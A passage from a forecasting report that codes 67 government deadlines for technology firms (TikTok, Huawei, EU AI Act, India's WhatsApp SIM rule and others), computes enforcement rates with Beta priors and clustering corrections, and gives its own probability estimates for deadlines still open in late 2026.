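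More often the law sets a fixed start date for the duty, and a late supporting document only gives companies an argument for more time. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules, whose standards were unfinished. It did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, whose code of practice came out late but before the duties began. For forecasting, whether the document will exist by the start date therefore matters more than whether it met its own deadline.

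### Whether the figures apply to technology firms

The sanctions figures are a poor guide to an ultimatum against a messaging app because states differ from firms. A country under sanctions can retaliate, and it can't leave the world economy the way a company can close its office in Brazil. A government also has more direct power over a company that needs its licence than over another state. The figures are more useful when a foreign government backs the company, as with TikTok's sale, or when the measure is part of a trade dispute, as with the Affiliates Rule. Trade disputes make up 672 of the 1,412 cases in TIES.

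The 47 percent figure for agencies is a poor guide to whether a regulator will block an app next week. An agency may miss a drafting date because it is overworked or because Congress gave it an impossible timetable, whereas a regulator that lets a company ignore a deadline has usually made a choice. The figure is useful only for laws that depend on unfinished rules.

Still, governments do postpone enforcement for years at a time. Sylvester (2024) discusses REAL ID, the US law that sets national standards for driving licences and other identity documents. In December 2022 the government postponed full enforcement again, to May 2025, about 17 years after the first compliance deadline.

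Most of the data are also old. TIES stops in 2005, Atherley's deadlines in 2014 and the Interior Department laws in 1987. The TIES researchers had hoped to extend it to 2010 but gave up because the information on recent cases was incomplete and many disputes were still open. A newer dataset, the University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT*, covers 325 sanctions threatened or imposed by the EU, the United States and the United Nations from 1989 to 2015, but it is partly built on TIES, so it isn't an independent check. For agencies, recent scholarship mostly repeats the older numbers. Mastrodimos (2023) gives the same total as Atherley, more than 1,400 missed deadlines, and Wu relies on the counts from 2005 and 2008.

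The most recent count of threats, Bloomberg's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026), covers only one president. It includes 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between Trump's election in November 2024 and late January 2026. He had followed through on about a quarter, while about 43 percent had been withdrawn or not yet imposed.

A quarter is well below the 46 to 50 percent for sanctions, but the comparison is partly unfair to Trump because some of his threats were less than three weeks old, while governments in the sanctions data had at least a year. The pattern within the 49 cases may be more useful than the total. The analysts found that Trump generally retreated from his most attention-grabbing threats, especially those that would have sharply raised the average US tariff or endangered the trade truce with China.

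## Calculating the rates from the coded cases

Huawei's temporary licence of 2019 to 2020 and the TikTok law, which took effect in January 2025, each had six deadlines. The US government postponed nine of the twelve, but it let the licence expire in August 2020 and accepted a deal for TikTok's American business in January 2026.

| Dispute | Deadlines | Postponed | Took effect or complied | How it ended |
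|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's licence | 6 | 5 | 1 | Restriction took effect |
| TikTok law | 6 | 4 | 2 | Settlement |

Counted by deadline, nine out of twelve slipped. Counted by dispute, governments followed through in two out of two. Both rates are correct, and they differ because each postponement adds another deadline to the record, while a dispute ends only once.

The nine exclude TikTok's January 2025 deadline, which is coded as having taken effect because Trump paused enforcement only the next day. Counting it as a postponement would raise the total to ten out of twelve.

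### The combined rates

Of the 67 deadlines counted in the five case sections, 38 (57 percent) held. A deadline counts as held if the measure took effect or the company complied first.

| Class of measure | Deadlines | Took effect | Complied | Postponed | Lapsed | Blocked | Withdrawn | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US orders to sell or stop operating | 19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 (32%) |
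| US export controls | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 (30%) |
| Data storage and transfer rules | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 (57%) |
| Ultimatums to social networks and messaging services | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 (86%) |
| AI laws and orders to AI firms | 17 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 (76%) |
| All | 67 | 29 (43%) | 9 (13%) | 20 (30%) | 5 (7%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 38 (57%) |

TikTok and Huawei's licence account for twelve of the twenty postponements.

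The 67 deadlines belong to 38 disputes, and each dispute is coded by the outcome of its last deadline. Two disputes, over the Affiliates Rule and the EU's high-risk AI rules, are still open because their new deadlines have not yet arrived. In 31 of the other 36 disputes (86 percent), the last deadline held.

| Class of measure | Disputes | Took effect | Complied | Lapsed | Withdrawn | Still open | Held, of those closed |
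|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US orders to sell or stop operating | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| US export controls | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Data storage and transfer rules | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Ultimatums to social networks and messaging services | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 11 |
| AI laws and orders to AI firms | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 of 12 |
| All | 38 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 31 of 36 (86%) |

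Even the three lapsed disputes, over Russian users' data, Indian payment data and Jupiter Systems, ended badly for the companies. Governments gave up their demands in only two of the 36 closed disputes, when the Commerce Department dropped the AI diffusion rule and Colorado repealed its AI law.

Neither rate is quite right for a company facing the first deadline of a new dispute. First deadlines held in 27 of the 38 disputes, or 71 percent. (The figure is 26 if the EU's labelling dispute counts as postponed. It had two deadlines on the same day, and only one took effect.)

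Governments held to 17 of 24 deadlines (71 percent) in laws and rules for a whole class of companies, and to 21 of 43 (49 percent) in demands on particular companies. The difference comes entirely from the disputes over TikTok and Huawei's licence. Without those two, demands on particular companies held in 18 of 25 cases (72 percent). It is a little surprising that the broad rules did no better, because a broad rule counts as having taken effect even if nobody obeys it.

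The later status is known for 31 of the 38 deadlines that held. Governments or courts reversed four of these measures within a year, and another eight are less than a year old. Excluding those eight leaves 23 measures, of which 19, or 83 percent, were still in place after a year.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

The deadline held in all eleven disputes over ultimatums, but that doesn't make it certain to hold in a twelfth. With so few cases, a forecaster needs a method that moves the raw rate away from 0 or 100 percent and shows how uncertain the estimate is.

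The usual method starts from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is before one looks at the cases. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. They work like imaginary earlier cases, with a that held and b that did not. If k of n real deadlines then hold, the new estimate, which statisticians call the posterior mean, is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Setting a and b to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Three of the twelve Huawei and TikTok deadlines held, so the estimated rate is 4/14, or 29 percent. If the January 2025 deadline counts as postponed, two held and the estimate is 3/14, or 21 percent. The eleven ultimatum disputes give 12/13, or 92 percent.

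The updated curve is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its middle 90 percent gives an interval for the true rate. For three out of twelve, the interval runs from 11 to 49 percent, calculated with the spreadsheet formulas BETA.INV(0.05, 4, 10) and BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 10). For the eleven ultimatum disputes, it runs from 78 to almost 100 percent.

A forecaster who has relevant evidence can start from a stronger prior. For example, governments carried out about half of their recorded sanctions threats. Setting a and b to 5 would give that record the weight of ten cases and raise the estimate for three out of twelve to 8/22, or 36 percent. But states differ so much from companies that ten cases may be too much weight. The choice of prior matters less as real cases accumulate. For all 67 deadlines, both priors give 56 or 57 percent.

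### Why deadlines in one dispute are not independent

The intervals above are too narrow because the calculation treats the deadlines as independent of one another. Huawei's five extensions came from the same office and dealt with the same problem, so the third added little information to the first two. In four of the extension rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security used nearly the same sentence, announcing that the government "has decided to extend" the licence, and replaced one date with another. The remaining extension, in November 2019, did not change the permitted activities, according to the legal alert *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019).

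Two deadlines sometimes fall on the same day. TikTok's deadlines for losing its hosting and for being sold were both 12 November 2020, and each has its own row in the table.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it by dividing the number of cases:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of deadlines, m is the number per dispute, and r measures how similar the outcomes within a dispute are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. For Huawei's licence and the TikTok law, n is 12 and m is 6. If r is 0.8, the divisor is 5, and the twelve deadlines carry as much information as 2.4 independent cases.

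Three out of twelve then becomes 0.6 out of 2.4. With the uniform prior, the estimate rises from 29 to 36 percent, and the interval widens to between 7 and 74 percent. So these two disputes are very weak evidence of how a third would go, even though they involved many deadlines.

The value of 0.8 for r is a judgment. An analysis of variance across all 67 deadlines puts r at about 0.34, which would make the twelve deadlines count as 4.4 cases. The 0.34 figure is probably too low. A dispute often ends when a deadline finally holds, so long disputes tend to contain both outcomes, and their deadlines look less alike than the decisions behind them.

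Disputes on the full list vary in length, so m must be an average weighted toward the longer ones. That average is 3.9. With r at 0.8, the 67 deadlines provide about as much information as 20 independent cases, and the interval around the 57 percent rate widens from 47–66 percent to 39–73 percent.

Counting by dispute avoids most of this problem. The interval for 31 of 36 disputes is 74 to 93 percent, which is still somewhat too narrow because Justice Moraes alone decided four of the disputes and five others come from the EU's AI Act.

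### Testing the results

The two main rates survive most reasonable changes to the list and the codes, but the rates for single classes are much less stable.

| Change | Deadlines that held | Closed disputes that held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 of 67 (57%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Leave out TikTok | 36 of 55 (65%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Leave out Huawei's licence | 37 of 61 (61%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Allow 90 days instead of 30 | 40 of 67 (60%) | 32 of 36 (89%) |
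| Decide disputed codes against the government | 35 of 67 (52%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Decide disputed codes in the government's favour | 39 of 67 (58%) | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Count unresolved cases as not held | 38 of 70 (54%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Count unresolved cases as held | 41 of 70 (59%) | 36 of 41 (88%) |

#### Leaving out one dispute

Leaving out each dispute in turn gives deadline rates between 55 and 65 percent. TikTok makes by far the biggest difference. Without it, the rate for American orders to sell or stop operating rises from 32 to 57 percent, and without Huawei's licence the rate for export controls rises from 30 to 50 percent. The low rates for these two classes are therefore mostly due to two companies. Removing all five of Moraes's deadlines lowers the rate for ultimatums only from 86 to 78 percent.

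TikTok could also be counted as two disputes, since the 2020 orders and the 2024 law had different legal bases. The White House order of September 2025 supports counting them as one, because in it Trump both approved the deal and amended the 2020 order to sell, so that its prohibition would end once CFIUS reached an agreement with certain investors. Splitting TikTok in two would add a dispute that lapsed and lower the dispute rate to 31 of 37, or 84 percent.

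#### A longer window

Allowing 90 days instead of 30 changes two codes, both for Facebook and Twitter in Russia, where the fines of April 2019 and August 2021 came too late for the 30-day window. A 120-day window would also include Jupiter Systems, whose receiver arrived after 112 days, and raise the deadline rate to 61 percent. No plausible window would include India's restrictions on the card networks.

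#### Disputed codes

Three deadlines counted as held could reasonably count as not held. TikTok's January 2025 ban lasted about a day. Critics of the 2026 deal say it falls short of what the law required. The Commerce Department slightly softened its restriction on Huawei when the licence expired. Conversely, India's deadline could count as having taken effect, because the central bank's rule applied to a whole industry.

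Some disagreements over how to code a case do not affect whether its deadline counts as held. TikTok's deadline of 4 December 2020 is coded as lapsed because the government neither enforced nor formally extended it. Officially, enforcement was on hold so that talks could continue, according to 9to5Mac (2020). NDTV quoted a Treasury spokesperson as saying that CFIUS was "engaging with ByteDance to complete the divestment". That sounds like a postponement without a new date, but the deadline counts as not held under either code.

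#### Unresolved cases

Five cases have no final outcome in the tables: the two open disputes, and the orders to sell Ralls's wind farm projects, StayNTouch, and MineOne's mining site. Counting all five as failures lowers the dispute rate to 76 percent, the largest change in the table. The three orders to sell add only three deadlines, so the deadline rate changes less.

### Cases that are easy to find

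None of these tests can correct for cases missing from the list. The 67 deadlines behind the rates left a public record and were easy to find, so they are not a random sample of the deadlines governments have set for technology firms. The intervals account for chance but not for how the cases were found.

Several biases are likely, and they do not all affect the rate in the same direction. Disputes with many extensions appear in the news each time a deadline approaches, so they are more likely to be listed, and each adds more rows to the list. This lowers the share of deadlines that held. Sudden blocks of popular apps are just as easy to find, which raises that share.

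If the list omits ten lapsed ultimatums to social networks and messaging services, the enforcement rate for those firms would be 12 of 24, or 50 percent, instead of 86 percent. Ten omissions seems plausible for a decade of threats by governments around the world.

The coded cases also leave out companies that gave way before any public deadline. By early 2020 presidents had blocked five foreign investments, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that other companies may have withdrawn their deals to avoid being blocked. Withdrawals and abandonments of deals under CFIUS review rose in 2025, including those caused by national security concerns, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

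#### Comparison with closed lists

A closed list contains every measure of a certain type, whatever happened afterwards, so well-known cases aren't overrepresented. The best one available here is the Congressional Research Service's list of eleven presidential orders under the CFIUS law. The Service marks only two of them as not enforced.

That 82 percent can't be compared directly with the 32 percent of deadlines that held in the hand-picked table of American orders, because it counts orders rather than dates. Among the seven orders that required an owner to sell, the first deadline clearly held only for HieFo. It may also have held for MineOne and for the aircraft parts maker in 1990, so the first deadline held in at most three of the seven, if Ralls and StayNTouch were indeed late.

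In the hand-picked table, first deadlines held in three of five disputes. The closed list therefore provides no evidence that choosing famous cases understated how often the government keeps its deadlines. The hand-picked cases may even overstate it, because they include Grindr, whose owner had negotiated its own deadline, and Kaspersky, which faced a ban instead of an order to sell.

Even with a closed list of cases, the count depends on which orders are included. Fenwick's *And Then There Were 10* (2025) calls the Jupiter order the tenth "divestment order of its kind". That count matches the Congressional Research Service's list only if it includes the four orders that blocked purchases before they were completed, when there was nothing to divest.

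Laws with a published timetable provide another nearly complete list of deadlines. Six of the eight coded dates from the EU's AI Act took effect (75 percent), compared with seven of the nine other AI deadlines (78 percent). The similarity is mildly reassuring, although nine cases is not many.

Sanctions researchers have faced the same problem on a larger scale. Morgan and colleagues found that the cases in their earlier dataset with no known end date were typically low-profile economic disputes. Leaving those dates blank could make such disputes seem to last longer than they do, so the researchers added a variable for the last date each case was known to be open.

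Morgan and colleagues also had to decide which threats to leave out. American law threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device, so in a sense the United States is always threatening every country. They counted only explicit threats relevant to a particular country, because counting the rest would "vastly overstate the effectiveness of threats". Technology laws raise a similar difficulty. Hundreds of minor rules probably start on schedule every year without attracting attention, and including them all would push the deadline rate well above 57 percent. It would also make the rate less useful to a company facing a deadline it is still disputing with the government.

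## Adjusting the rate to a particular deadline

Governments postponed 20 of the 67 coded deadlines, or 30 percent. Someone facing a particular deadline usually also knows whether the ban takes effect automatically, whether the rules are finished and how many voters would miss the product. These details can justify a higher or lower forecast, but none of the seven features discussed here cleanly separates the coded cases by outcome. The evidence is strongest for unfinished rules and burdens on the government's own citizens. Deadlines with an automatic start date hold about as often as those without one.

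### Automatic deadlines

In theory an automatic deadline should hold more often, because the measure starts even if officials are busy or undecided. TikTok's history fits this. ByteDance's December 2020 deadline to sell passed quietly because enforcing it required a lawsuit, but the January 2025 ban applied by law and the app disappeared from the app stores. However, the Commerce Department extended Huawei's temporary licence five times, even though it was set to expire automatically.

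Automatic and discretionary deadlines held about equally often. Sorting them takes some judgment, but about 40 of the 67 deadlines were automatic, and 22 of those held (55 percent), compared with 16 of the 27 discretionary ones (59 percent). Without the deadlines for TikTok and Huawei's licence, automatic deadlines held slightly more often, as expected: 19 of 25 (76 percent), compared with 16 of 24 discretionary ones (67 percent).

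All five lapsed deadlines were discretionary. An automatic deadline fails only if somebody stops it, usually in public, so if the date passes with no announcement, companies know that the measure applies. When a discretionary deadline passes with no announcement, they can't tell whether the government will enforce it. American Express waited two and a half years to learn whether India's central bank would enforce its deadline.

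Even the small gap may have another cause. Wu points out that Congress hands rulemaking to agencies partly because it can't specify the content itself, which also makes it hard to write a default in advance. Automatic deadlines may therefore tend to cover duties that are simple to define, which are easier to start on time.

### Who can stop the measure

A deadline should be firmer if only a legislature can change it than if a single official can. The Commerce Department moved Huawei's deadline on its own with a short rule. When European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act in July 2025, no single official could have granted it, and the duties for general-purpose models began a few weeks later. But the EU's lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems the following year.

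For a particular deadline, asking who can stop enforcement is more useful than asking who can change the date, as TikTok's case shows. Congress wrote the app's deadline into law, but the law also made the Attorney General the only person who can enforce it, and the Attorney General answers to the president. Trump relied on that clause when he paused enforcement for the fifth time, in the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025).

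An official who can postpone a deadline may not want to. India's central bank and China's internet regulator could each have moved their own deadlines but did not.

Legislatures give more warning of a postponement than a single official does. The European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk AI rules more than eight months before they were due. If only a legislature can postpone a deadline and nobody has introduced a bill with a few months left, a postponement is unlikely. A single official can postpone a deadline on the last day, so a lack of news before then means little. Three of Huawei's five extensions came on the day the licence was due to expire.

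A change of government explains some of these cases better than the number of people who had to agree. Trump's administration dropped Biden's AI diffusion rule, and Trump suspended the TikTok ban on his first day back in office. Wu notes that agencies under a new president may also neglect rules required by laws the president dislikes. But the ban on Kaspersky survived the same change of president, so a forecaster should ask both whether the new officials chose the measure and whether they object to it.

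### Courts

Courts matter most when the government's legal authority is doubtful, though a court defeat can delay a measure without ending it. In 2020 Trump tried to ban TikTok under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and judges blocked him (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Congress then passed a law naming the app, the Supreme Court upheld it, and the ban began on time. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump, tariffs and ‘TACO’*, the Supreme Court later ruled 6–3 that the 1977 law did not let Trump impose broad tariffs on most trading partners. He then used a different law to impose a 10 percent tariff.

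Anthropic's strong lawsuit did not stop the deadline. Judge Lin eventually found most of the government's measures unlawful, but her first order came a month after they were announced. To block a deadline, a company needs a judge who will act before the date. Courts acted in time to block only two of the 67 deadlines, both TikTok's in 2020.

### Unfinished rules

Companies have a good argument for delay when nobody has told them how to comply. The EU kept its deadline for general-purpose models, whose code of practice came out three weeks before the duties began, but postponed the one for high-risk systems, whose standards were unfinished. The AI diffusion rule is the exception, because the US government dropped it even though its text was complete.

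Research on American agencies can help a forecaster judge whether a document will be ready. Atherley cites estimates that agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to finalize a proposed rule, not counting the time spent writing the proposal. If a company's duties depend on a rule that the agency has not proposed a year before the deadline, the rule will probably be late, even if the agency has a legal deadline. Wu reports that such deadlines speed up rulemaking by only about 100 days on average.

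An agency may miss a deadline because it has too much work, is incompetent or is doing what an industry wants. In Atherley's data, agencies met more deadlines in presidents' second terms than in their first, and met 65 percent in Bill Clinton's second term. This is consistent with new administrations taking time to get organised, but the data cover only three presidents.

Officials can also use unfinished rules as an excuse for delay. An excuse that usually comes before a delay still helps forecast one, so whether the rules are the real obstacle matters mainly once they are finished. If they were, the deadline should now hold, but if not, officials may find another excuse.

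### Costs to voters and domestic firms

The US government kept extending Huawei's licence but refused to extend the grace period for foreign-made chips, probably because rural telecoms providers relied on the licence and ending it would have done more harm at home. Nepal is a counterexample. Its government blocked nearly every popular social network, which did great harm to its citizens and eventually to the government itself.

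Political scientists have studied a competing pressure called audience costs, the support a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. If audience costs are high, announcing a deadline itself commits the leader to enforcing it.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments and found that the public punishes leaders for backing down, more severely when a crisis has escalated further. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) found hardly any sign of this effect in real crises since 1945. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about the policy than about consistency.

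The disagreement is partly about method, because survey respondents see a broken threat described in isolation, while voters in a real crisis have other things to think about. But real crises are a biased sample too. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making empty threats, so the retreats that would be punished most never happen.

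The study closest to the technology cases, Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* (2021), asked Americans in 2019 about a hypothetical president who threatened tariffs and then either imposed them or backed down. Respondents disliked the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices. *Political Costs of Trade War Tariffs*, which studied real events, reports that support for Trump fell immediately after China announced retaliatory tariffs in June 2018. People worried mainly about the national economy and much less about their own finances.

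Like a tariff, a ban on a popular app does much of its harm to the government's own citizens. An official who postpones such a ban probably loses little by breaking his word, so a firm public promise to enforce it deserves little weight. A ban that barely harms voters is closer to the cases Tomz studied, and backing down from it may be more embarrassing.

### Substitutes

Users complain less about losing a product if they can easily replace it. The ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software lasted, while the TikTok ban ended after about a day. Indonesia's block of PayPal doesn't fit this pattern, because freelancers had no quick substitute.

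But the government reopened PayPal for withdrawals the next day, and Nepal's block of social networks lasted only four days. A lack of substitutes therefore seems to be a better predictor of how long a measure will last than of whether it will start. Brazil's block of X is a partial exception, since it lasted 39 days, until the company gave in.

### Bargaining between governments

A government may postpone a measure because another government offers something in return. The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule while China did the same for its mineral controls. The ban on Kaspersky, which was not part of any announced bargain with Russia, began on schedule. But the permission to ship American equipment freely to chip plants in China also ended on schedule, two months into the trade truce.

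The TikTok deadline belongs in the same category as the Affiliates Rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the White House and the Chinese government reached a deal in principle in September 2025, and Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* reports that both governments approved the final version.

A forecaster should count a measure as a bargaining chip only if officials have publicly linked it to a negotiation before the deadline. Otherwise, it is easy to apply the label in hindsight to any measure that was postponed.

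Morgan and Kobayashi find that governments in sanctions disputes take little notice of each other, and they think the behaviour of firms may matter more. Firms respond to sanctions by finding new suppliers or customers, so most of the cost comes early. If the same is true of technology deadlines, each postponement gives customers time to adjust and makes the measure cheaper to enforce. This would explain why the government finally let Huawei's licence expire. It explains the TikTok case less well, because TikTok's users showed no sign of leaving during the pauses.

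### Turning evidence into odds

Forecasters can combine a base rate with evidence by using odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 30 percent chance of postponement is therefore odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The next step is to estimate how much more often a piece of evidence appears before deadlines that slip than before deadlines that don't. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and

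new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose officials formally proposed a delay before 60 percent of the deadlines that slipped and 20 percent of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a formal proposal raises the odds of a slip from 0.43 to 1.29, which is a probability of 56 percent (1.29 divided by 2.29). The ratio multiplies the odds, so it would be a mistake to triple the original 30 percent probability and forecast 90 percent.

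Evidence that a deadline will hold has a ratio below 1. A ratio of one third would lower the same 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

The coded cases can sometimes supply the ratio. Automatic deadlines make up 18 of the 29 deadlines that did not hold (62 percent) and 22 of the 38 that did (58 percent). The ratio, 1.07, is close enough to 1 to ignore. Most features have too few cases for a reliable calculation, so the ratio has to be a judgment, and a ratio above 3 needs an unusually good reason.

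#### Features that overlap

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each feature adds new information. Harm to voters and a lack of substitutes often overlap, because users complain mostly about losing products they can't replace. If each has a ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 9 and raises a 30 percent forecast to 79 percent. If the second adds nothing to the first, the forecast should be only 56 percent. The second ratio should measure how much more often that feature appears before slipped deadlines than before enforced ones, among cases that already have the first feature. If that ratio is 1.5, the forecast is 66 percent.

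The error grows as the checklist gets longer. Seven features, each with a modest ratio of 1.5, would raise a 30 percent estimate to 88 percent if all of them pointed toward delay. But the features mostly reflect three underlying questions: who can stop the measure, whether the rules are ready, and who would be hurt. Using one ratio of 1.5 for each question gives 59 percent.

The starting rate may also already reflect a feature of the deadline. Governments postponed six of the ten export control deadlines, partly because one office could move most of those dates. A forecaster who starts from that 60 percent should not raise it just because one office can move the deadline in question.

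### Repeated extensions

When a government has already postponed a deadline, the simplest model assumes that it postpones every date with the same probability, q, whatever happened before. It postpones the first k dates in a row with probability q × q × ... × q, or q^k. The chance that the matter is resolved by the kth date is therefore

1 − q^k

There is always a first date. A second follows with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of dates is

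1 + q + q² + ... = 1 / (1 − q)

If q, the chance that a given date is postponed, is 30 percent, the chance of resolution is 70 percent by the first date and 91 percent by the second, and the average dispute has 1.4 dates. If q is 75 percent, as in the combined record of Huawei's licence and the TikTok law, the chance of resolution is only 58 percent by the third date, and the average dispute has four dates. A dispute counts as resolved once the postponements end, even if the final date lapses, as ByteDance's last 2020 deadline to sell did.

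The coded cases do not support a constant q across all disputes:

| Postponements in a row before this date | Dates | Postponed again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| One | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Two | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Three | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Four | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Five | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Governments postponed 22 percent of dates that did not follow a postponement and 50 percent (9 of 18) of those that did. At the 50 percent rate, a company that has just received an extension should expect about two more dates, including the new one.

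One explanation is that extensions encourage companies to stop preparing, which makes the next extension harder to refuse. Another is that some disputes have a high q from the start, and those disputes reach a third or fourth date. The cases slightly support the second explanation. Excluding TikTok and Huawei's licence, governments postponed one of the six dates that followed a postponement and seven of the other 43, which is about the same rate.

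The Beta distribution can describe such differences between disputes. Let a be a number of imaginary postponements and b a number of imaginary dates without one. After k postponements in a row, the chance of another is

(a + k) / (a + b + k)

With a = 1 and b = 3, the formula gives a chance of 25 percent for the first date, 40 percent after one postponement and 50 percent after two. These figures are close to the observed shares, but a and b were chosen with those shares in mind, so the fit is not an independent test. After five postponements, the formula gives 67 percent.

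A 67 percent chance would have been a reasonable starting forecast for another Huawei extension in August 2020, but it doesn't account for officials running out of reasons to wait. The Commerce Department's warning in May, which advised companies to prepare individual licence applications, was evidence against a sixth extension. If such a warning is three times as likely before a final expiry as before another extension, the odds of an extension fall from 2 to 0.67. The forecast therefore falls to 40 percent, which makes expiry somewhat more likely than an extension.

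### Signs of a last extension

Shrinking extensions are a poor predictor of enforcement. Huawei's first two extensions lasted about 90 days each and the next two about 45, which suggested the end was near, but the fifth and last was 90 days. Trump's pauses for TikTok grew from 75 days to 120, but the final order overlapped with the one before it and moved the deadline by only 38 days, so the added time shrank. ByteDance's two extensions in 2020 lasted fifteen days and then seven, and no enforcement followed.

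A signed deal is much better evidence of a coming settlement than an unsigned one. Investors signed the TikTok agreement in December 2025, and it closed the next month, a day before the deadline. Trump had approved an earlier TikTok deal in principle in September 2020, but it was never completed. In March 2026 a Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on the same day the company received the formal letters punishing it.

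Official warnings vary in quality. The Commerce Department's warning to Huawei's suppliers in May 2020 proved right. But in the same notice, which AJOT reprinted, the department also promised to announce the terms of "any future general licenses", so it could still have issued more of them.

Emphatic wording can be poor evidence that a government will enforce a deadline. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on countries that trade with Iran, calling them "final" and effective immediately. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?*, he did not follow up. Practical instructions, such as which form to file after the deadline, are better evidence because officials have to do some work to prepare them.

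Harsh treatment of a company in other matters doesn't help predict whether a government will enforce a deadline either. When the Commerce Department granted Huawei its first extension, it also added 46 more of the company's affiliates to the Entity List, according to Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019). The department later granted Huawei four more extensions.

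Checking whether the government's stated reason for waiting still applies is often more useful. By August 2020 the department had read the public comments it had asked for, and Congress had passed a law to help rural carriers replace Huawei's equipment, though it had not yet provided the money. This check failed with TikTok. Trump first said he needed time to review the intelligence and negotiate, and he kept extending the pause long after any review could have finished. The negotiation had no natural end, so that reason applied until the deal was signed.

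## Forecasting deadlines that are still open

India has given WhatsApp until 31 December 2026 to make its accounts work only when the user's registered SIM card is in the phone. WhatsApp will probably miss the deadline, and the government probably won't punish the company in January. Three more deadlines fall by 10 January 2027, and the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems are due in December 2027. The probabilities below are this report's estimates as of 6 December 2026.

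| Deadline | What would count as holding | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | WhatsApp meets India's SIM rule, or India penalises it, by 30 January | 30% |
| 1 January 2027 | The US ban on services from the network operator RETN takes effect | 85% |
| 1 January 2027 | The duties in Colorado's new AI law begin | 90% |
| 10 January 2027 | The US Affiliates Rule returns by 9 February | 15% |
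| 2 December 2027 | The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems begin | 65% |

### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question needs an exact measure, a closing date and a source for settling the answer. In 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked whether any country would ban OpenAI's models, or regulate them in a way that would "ultimately block access", between the start of June and the end of October. The dates are clear, but forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the measure would cover a repeat of what happened in Italy that spring, when the regulator restricted ChatGPT and OpenAI itself cut off Italian users.

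"Will India enforce its SIM rule?" is much worse, because it mixes up three things that can have different answers. They need separate questions:

- **The date holds.** By 30 January 2027, will WhatsApp require the registered SIM for at least half of its Indian accounts, or will the government have penalised it for not doing so?
- **A penalty follows.** By 31 December 2027, will the government have fined, blocked or otherwise formally penalised any messaging service for breaking the SIM rule?
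- **It stands a year later.** On 31 December 2027, will WhatsApp require the registered SIM for at least half of its Indian accounts?

The closing date of 30 January allows the usual 30 days. The threshold is half the accounts because WhatsApp has offered to cover a small minority of them, and people would otherwise argue about whether that was compliance. A public statement by WhatsApp or the telecoms department should settle each question. If neither makes a statement, a Reuters report based on documents can be used instead, and if there is no such report, the answer is no.

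It also helps to check what the government has demanded. EconoTimes' *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (2026) notes that the minister who announced the current deadline gave no date by which users should first see a change. A question about what users notice on New Year's Day would therefore test something the government never ordered.

### How India's SIM deadline moved

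A messaging app typically checks a phone number once, by texting a code to it, so the account keeps working after the SIM is removed or deactivated. India's telecoms department says criminals abroad use such accounts for "digital arrest" scams, in which they pose as police on video calls and frighten people into sending money.

On 28 November 2025 the Department of Telecommunications ordered eight services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Snapchat, to close this gap. Their apps must not work unless the registered SIM is active and in the phone (*DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers*, 2025). The services also had to log users out of web versions at least every six hours. They had until 26 February 2026 (90 days) to comply and until 28 March 2026 (120 days) to report on their compliance.

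In late February the government sounded firm. News Arena India's *SIM binding becomes mandatory from March 1* (2026) gave the deadline as 28 February and reported that there would be no extension. Communications Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia told reporters that "there can be no compromise" on national security issues, according to ThePrint.

The extension to 31 December became public about five weeks later. The government also dropped the six-hour limit and let services decide when to log people out based on risk, as Rediff's *Govt Extends SIM-Binding Deadline for WhatsApp, Telegram Till Dec 31* (2026) reported. Under the codes used here, the February deadline lapsed and the March deadline was postponed. Neither is among the 67 coded deadlines, so the rates calculated from those do not include this dispute.

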